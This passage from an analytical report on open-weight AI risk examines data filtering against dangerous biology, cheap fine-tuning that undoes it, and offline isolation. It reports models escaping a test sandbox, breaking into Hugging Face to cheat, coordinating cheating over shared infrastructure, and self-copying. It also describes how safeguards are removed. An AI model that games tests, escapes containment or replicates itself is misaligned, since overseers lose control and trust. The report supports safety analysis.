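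The filter worked in two steps. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen", and a small AI classifier then decided which of those to remove. Together, these steps used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage.

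The researchers tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. So they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model doesn't see the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

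The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier methods withstood. Training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of harmful topics.

This is still a small obstacle in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train each model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in computing.

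O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap, but argue that good training data would be much harder to get. The biology text they used was fairly harmless, and it came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Collecting dangerous material would take rarer expertise. The argument is good for an amateur working alone but weaker for a state or a well-funded group, and it no longer applies once somebody publishes a retrained copy.

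### When the missing text is in the prompt

Filtering has another weakness, which users can exploit without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, because they could still use facts from a text that they didn't already know.

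Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. But none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right text could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is persuasive when the user only needs a fact, but less so when a novice has the right paper and can't follow it, because language models are especially good at explaining difficult papers.

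The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess.

### Tests on other models

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and some already filter their data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants.

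The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering reduced performance more in larger models, mostly on viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. But retraining restored the lost performance for less than $80. Getting the data is also a much smaller obstacle here than for O'Brien and colleagues' models, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public.

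Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported similar results in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, which introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for models of biological sequences. They found that fine-tuning could sometimes quickly restore knowledge excluded from the models' training data, and that some worrying information may be present even without fine-tuning.

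In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second defence to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed the 20% of the training text most closely related to it. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. In their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, this made the safeguard take about 20 times as much retraining to undo, with very little effect on general ability.

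| Study | Largest model | What the researchers left out | Retraining needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Text related to biological threats | Up to 305 million tokens, about $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47–79 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1 billion | Medical text | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, both defences | 1 billion | Medical text | 2.09 million tokens |

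The token counts in the table aren't directly comparable because O'Brien and colleagues measured how well a model answered questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, a skill it may relearn sooner. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens that model was originally trained on, so relearning is still quite easy despite being "20 times harder".

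### Would filtering work on a frontier model?

GLM-5.3 is more than 100 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models, and Kimi K3 about 400 times. The trend with size is mildly encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models cost more to restore. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, undoing filtering alone took about seven times as much computing for a model nine times as large. The number of tokens needed fell slightly as models grew, but each token takes more computing in a larger model.

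If the cost rose in proportion to model size, undoing the filter on a model as large as GLM-5.3 would take very roughly $5,000 of computing, which is less than the price of the cheapest desktop in this comparison that can run it. At that cost, filtering would stop many individuals but few organisations.

Among capable open-weight models, gpt-oss is the best-documented example of filtering dangerous biology out of training data, and Casper and colleagues judge the filtering ineffective. The filter may not have been strict enough, since OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by only about half.

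Maiwald and colleagues also cite Llama 3 and Gemma 3 as examples of filtering in widely used models. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the leading developers who mentioned filtering didn't say precisely what they had removed or how they had checked that the filtering worked. Z.ai and Concordia AI call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but Z.ai doesn't appear to have reported using it for dangerous biology in GLM-5.3.

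A newer approach confines knowledge of a dangerous subject to a small set of parameters during training. Developers can delete those parameters before releasing the weights, which might keep the knowledge out of the public version. They could still offer the full model to trusted users through a hosted service. Researchers have tried this on models with up to 5 billion parameters.

### Why hacking is harder to filter

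Filtering training data seems to work best on broad areas of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it less effective against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the few documents that contain it, but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere.

Hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. A model has to understand what a program does to find a flaw in it, and then write working code to exploit that flaw. A developer could remove published attacks from the training data, but removing the programming text as well would ruin the model for most customers. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of abilities so closely connected that nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate them.

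A filter on the pretraining text also wouldn't have prevented GLM-5.3's gains in hacking, which came from practice after pretraining. Z.ai could have skipped that practice, but that would have made the model less useful to defenders.

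## Does keeping a model offline make it less dangerous?

Keeping a model offline makes that copy much less dangerous only for uses that need a connection. An offline model can't attack a company's network or copy itself to a rented server, but it can still explain a laboratory method or search for flaws in software the user has already downloaded. Keeping one copy offline is also weak evidence that it was safe to publish the weights, because any other holder can connect their own copy.

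### Which harms need a connection?

| Hazard | Does the harm need a connection? | What the model loses offline | Who could notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on biology | No, because the harm comes from laboratory work | Live search, which matters most for obscure facts | Suppliers of DNA and materials, and colleagues |
| Finding software flaws | No, if the user has a copy of the software | Little, if the user has installed the right tools | Probably nobody until someone uses or reports the flaw |
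| Attacking a live network | Yes | Almost everything except preparation | The target's security staff, and internet and cloud companies |
| Self-copying | Yes, to reach an outside machine | Outside machines to copy itself to, and rented computing | The owner of the machine |

Someone using an offline model can usually still go online themselves, so they can ask the model about an experiment and then order the supplies on a phone. In biology, the best chance of noticing misuse therefore comes when the user tries to buy something. CSIS describes DNA orders as a point where digital instructions can become physical material, and wants the US government to strengthen its 2023 framework for screening them. An update to the framework was due in August 2025, but a year later the government still hadn't finished it.

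A person can also carry information between an offline model and a live target, which lets the model do much of the preparation for an attack but very little of the attack itself. This works well for a single piece of attack code, which the model can write and test on a saved copy of the target's software, but it works poorly for a long attack, because the model has to see the result of each command before choosing the next. UK AISI's simulated company network takes 32 steps to break into, and a person would have to relay every command and reply.

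How far an offline model could copy itself depends on what "offline" means. In the Fudan University experiments, models made new copies on the machine they were running on, which needs no internet connection. A second copy on a home computer would have to share memory with the first, and the owner could switch both off. But a computer with no internet access may still be on an office network, and a model could use that network to reach other machines in the building. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves out the risk of loss of control for now, because Z.ai and Concordia AI found no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases that risk.

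### What does the same model lose without a browser?

The best way to measure what a model loses offline is to test the same model with and without web access. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) does this for a closed model built on an early version of o3 and trained to browse the web. The hacking scores in the table are the share of capture-the-flag puzzles that the model solved at least once in 12 attempts.

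| Test | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles, high-school level | 82% | 92% |
| Hacking puzzles, university level | 55% | 91% |
| Hacking puzzles, professional level | 47% | 70% |
| Tacit knowledge in biology | 68% | 72% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 27% | 28% |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 68% | 68% |
| Machine learning competitions (MLE-bench) | 11% | 11% |

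Most of the large gain that browsing seemed to give in hacking came from looking up answers. The puzzles were public, and the model often found other people's solutions. When OpenAI excluded attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions, the success rate for a single attempt fell from 56.8% to 39.0% on the university puzzles and from 29.6% to 17.7% on the professional ones. The remaining difference between browsing and not browsing was within the margin of error. This fits the later results for gpt-oss, which rarely found anything useful when it browsed during hacking puzzles.

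Looking up a published explanation of how to exploit a flaw may be cheating on a test, but it is a sensible way to attack a company that hasn't fixed the flaw. So the uncorrected scores are a better guide to attacks on known flaws, and the corrected ones to attacks on new flaws. A user who plans to work offline can save the explanations in advance.

Newer evidence from ordinary software work also suggests that agents rarely need to look things up online. *DoGBench* (2026) measures how well agents update software documentation. The researchers blocked internet access and reviewed 683 runs on tasks that no agent had completed acceptably. The agent had tried to fetch outside information that it needed for a correct answer in only 10 of those runs (1.5%). Most other blocked requests were for things like installing software, which a user can do beforehand. In an earlier pilot with web access,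 agents looked up the actual answer in 26 of 85 runs.

Many published scores may also be inflated by answers the agent found online. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that none of the benchmarks it surveyed cut off the agent's internet access at the network level, although two restricted what the agent could do. Many of these benchmarks use old bugs, so an agent with web search can find the official fix. Comparing such a score with one from a test without internet access will overstate how much ability a model loses offline.

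Biology is different, because browsing sometimes gives a model knowledge it lacks. OpenAI also tested deep research on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, and concluded that browsing helped because the model found useful information, not because it found the answers. Browsing also helps models answer simple factual questions. With a browser, o3 got 95.4% right on SimpleQA, a test of such questions, and OpenAI attributes the lower o3 results it published earlier to the lack of a browser. An offline biology user therefore loses some capability, but the four points on tacit knowledge and one point on protocols suggest that the loss is modest.

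OpenAI also tested skills that a model would need in order to acquire resources and run by itself, such as setting up a server for another language model. Browsing made no difference. But OpenAI had already supplied a machine with the necessary hardware, which an offline model can't get for itself.

These results are from February 2025. OpenAI had trained deep research to browse, so it was unusually dependent on the web. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Their greater knowledge might make them less dependent on search, but they are also better at using tools, so they may lose more capability without those tools.

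### Can saved documents replace the web?

A user can save a collection of documents and let the model search it without a connection. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a collection, built from 639 million documents, including filtered web pages, textbooks, computer code and scientific papers. The researchers split the documents into 1.9 billion passages of 256 words and turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages whose numbers best match the question's, ranks them again with a more accurate method and adds the best few to the prompt.

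Lyu and colleagues found that adding ten passages from their collection raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 48.3% to 55.1% across five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The collection matched or beat Google Search on all five. So for general questions, a user can replace most of what web search provides with a collection like this.

On GPQA's biology questions, however, the same set-up left the score unchanged at 47.4%. This is only weak evidence that saved documents don't help with biology, because GPQA's questions were designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. There were also few biology questions, and the score was several points higher or lower with some smaller collections of documents.

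The full collection needs 456 GB of memory, which would take up most of the memory in the largest Mac Studio and leave no room for a 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3. A hobbyist would need a second machine or a much narrower collection. But someone interested in a single subject doesn't need 639 million documents, and a few thousand papers fit easily on a laptop. Saved documents mainly lack recent information and anything the user didn't think to save.

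### How isolation protects people

The strongest argument for isolation is that it makes some actions impossible, however capable the model is. GLM-5.3 is skilled at writing exploits, but it cannot use them to attack a hospital's network if it has no path to that network. This holds even if the model misbehaves without being asked or someone has removed its safeguards.

Going offline also limits the user to the hardware they have on site. Someone with one gaming graphics card can't rent a larger machine to run the full GLM-5.3, and their small model can't pass a difficult step to a stronger hosted one. This is a bigger loss for a hobbyist than for a company with its own servers.

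The protection isolation gives depends on who enforces it. A home user who turns off the internet can turn it back on. An air gap is harder for an employee to undo, because the operator controls the building, the cables and the devices that people carry in.

Isolation that relies only on software is weaker. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face first escaped an isolated test environment. According to CSIS, they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and the information they took from Hugging Face helped them cheat on the test. Weeks earlier, other models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed training, but within days the models rebuilt their communication channel.

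Sometimes a model that is supposed to be offline can reach the internet without breaking out of its test environment. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) describes a hacking test by an outside company in which the prompt presented the environment as an offline simulation, although it had live internet access. Anthropic reported the mistake. In August, a similar mistake let Kimi K3 look up the answers to a test.

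In all three cases the machines had a route to the internet, and the evaluators relied on software to block it. A truly air-gapped machine has no such route for a model to find or an engineer to misconfigure. But people can still carry files off it, including any faulty or malicious code the model has written.

### Why isolation may not last

Most people who run models at home have no operator to enforce isolation, and connecting a model takes very little work. Ollama, for example, accepts requests only from the same machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Silent Brothers* reports that over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 machines in 130 countries whose copies of Ollama anyone could reach. More than 48% listed tool use among their models' capabilities.

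We can't tell from these figures what share of offline users reconnect, because the scan couldn't count machines that stayed offline. Many of the owners probably never meant to be offline. But the scan found large numbers of self-hosted models on connected machines, often with tools attached. SentinelLABS also points out that an attacker can use these models without owning any hardware, while the owner pays for the electricity.

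A model trained offline can use an internet connection without retraining. *RAG-R1* (2025) trained a model to answer questions by searching a local copy of Wikipedia, then tested it with live Google results, which it hadn't used in training. It did better than every other method in the comparison. So someone could develop a research assistant entirely offline and connect it later.

The user can also fine-tune an offline copy or remove its refusals without reconnecting it, though fine-tuning needs data and hardware. A disconnected copy may therefore become more dangerous over time as its owner retrains it, adds tools and saves more documents.

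Dangerous-capability thresholds account for this by describing the most the weights can do, not what one copy can do in its current setting. However, where people use a model is one of four factors in the framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI. The others are who might misuse the model, what it can do at its worst and how well society could cope.

Once a model's weights are public, people can run it anywhere, from a locked server room to a criminal's rented machine. Z.ai and Concordia AI conclude that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one. So even under a framework that considers where a model runs, a developer can't rate an open-weight model as less dangerous because some users keep it offline.

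### Nobody is watching

Offline use can make misuse harder to detect. The developer can't monitor a downloaded copy in any case, but someone who works online leaves other traces. A search engine receives their queries, a cloud company knows who rented its machines, and a website may record an unusual visitor. Someone who asks an offline model the same questions leaves none of these traces.

Offline use matters most for biology and for finding software flaws, because the user can do much of the work in private. A network attack eventually has to reach its target, which gives defenders a chance to detect it.

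Z.ai and Concordia AI suggest that a company could watch for misuse indirectly, by looking for patterns of abuse on similar hosted models or by monitoring the modified versions that people publish. These methods could reveal a new type of misuse, but they can't identify an individual who misuses a model offline on a laptop.

Privacy is also one of the main legitimate reasons to work offline. A doctor who doesn't want to send patients' records to a technology company gets the same protection from outside observation as someone planning a crime, and a developer can't give that protection to only one of them.

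### What happens with 10,000 copies?

Suppose 10,000 people each have an offline copy of a model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of connecting it to the internet. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

On average, ten copies would be connected. Each user is very likely to stay offline, but at least one will almost certainly connect.

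The assumption of independence matters. Suppose instead that all 10,000 people use the same program, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an update will connect every copy. Each copy is as likely to be connected as before, and the average number connected is still ten. But the chance that at least one is connected is now only 0.1%, and in that case all 10,000 are.

Real decisions are somewhere in between. If 100 organisations had 100 copies each, and each made one decision for all its copies, the chance of at least one connection would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. Most holders of a popular model are strangers in different countries, so their choices are fairly independent. Their software is less varied, though. SentinelLABS found the same 4-bit file format on 48% of the machines in its scan, and three model families dominated. A flaw or a changed setting in widely used software could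 therefore affect many copies at once.

The calculation also treats every holder as equally likely to connect, but a defence laboratory may have almost no chance of connecting, while a hobbyist who wants web search may be almost certain to. If even one person intends to connect their copy, the chance that at least one copy is connected is 100%, however careful everyone else is. For a popular model, this is much more realistic than assuming 10,000 equally cautious users.

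Connecting a copy isn't misuse, though. Most people who do it want to search the web, use the model from another room or let it work on their code. The SentinelLABS scan found at least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, with standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety training. The true number is probably higher, but removing safety instructions isn't proof of a crime either.

To estimate the chance of serious harm, we would need to multiply the chance of reconnection by the chance that a connected copy belongs to someone who wants to cause such harm and can. Suppose this is true of 1 in 10,000 connected copies. With 10,000 holders, the chance of at least one such case is about 0.1%. With 3 million holders, it is about 26%. These probabilities are invented, but the numbers of copies are plausible, since Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million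 a month. (One person can download a model many times, so the number of holders is smaller.) The risk from a release therefore depends heavily on how many people have the model and who they are, which an argument based only on the chance of reconnection leaves out.

### A safe machine or a safe release?

Keeping a model offline does far more to make one machine safe than to make the model's release safe. Imagine a hospital that runs GLM-5.3 on an air-gapped server to summarise patients' records. Strangers can't reach the model to ask it questions, and it can't send the records to anyone, even if it follows instructions to leak them hidden in a document. GLM-5.3's high scores on hacking tests are a weak reason to forbid this use.

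According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026), an organisation that runs an open-weight model itself takes over responsibility for access controls, logging, monitoring and testing. The hospital in effect becomes the provider, so it can record what its staff ask and close an employee's account. It should also test whether the server has no outside connection, rather than trusting a diagram or a setting.

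Isolation won't prevent some of the hospital's most likely problems. The model could leave an allergy out of a summary that a doctor then relies on. An employee could ask for help with something harmful and memorise the answer. The hospital has to manage these risks with trained staff and careful checks, as it would with any other medical software.

The hospital's air gap protects patients from only one copy of the weights Z.ai published. Z.ai can't require other users to stay offline, and it wouldn't know whether they did. Even offline, users could still get advice on biology and search saved software for flaws. A developer deciding whether to publish should therefore assume that some people will connect the model, retrain it and give it the best tools available.

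Isolation can help protect the machine a model runs on. If the weights aren't public, it can also help keep them from spreading, as it did when Microsoft installed a model based on GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. A hospital can guard a server running an open-weight model just as carefully, but anyone can still download the weights elsewhere.
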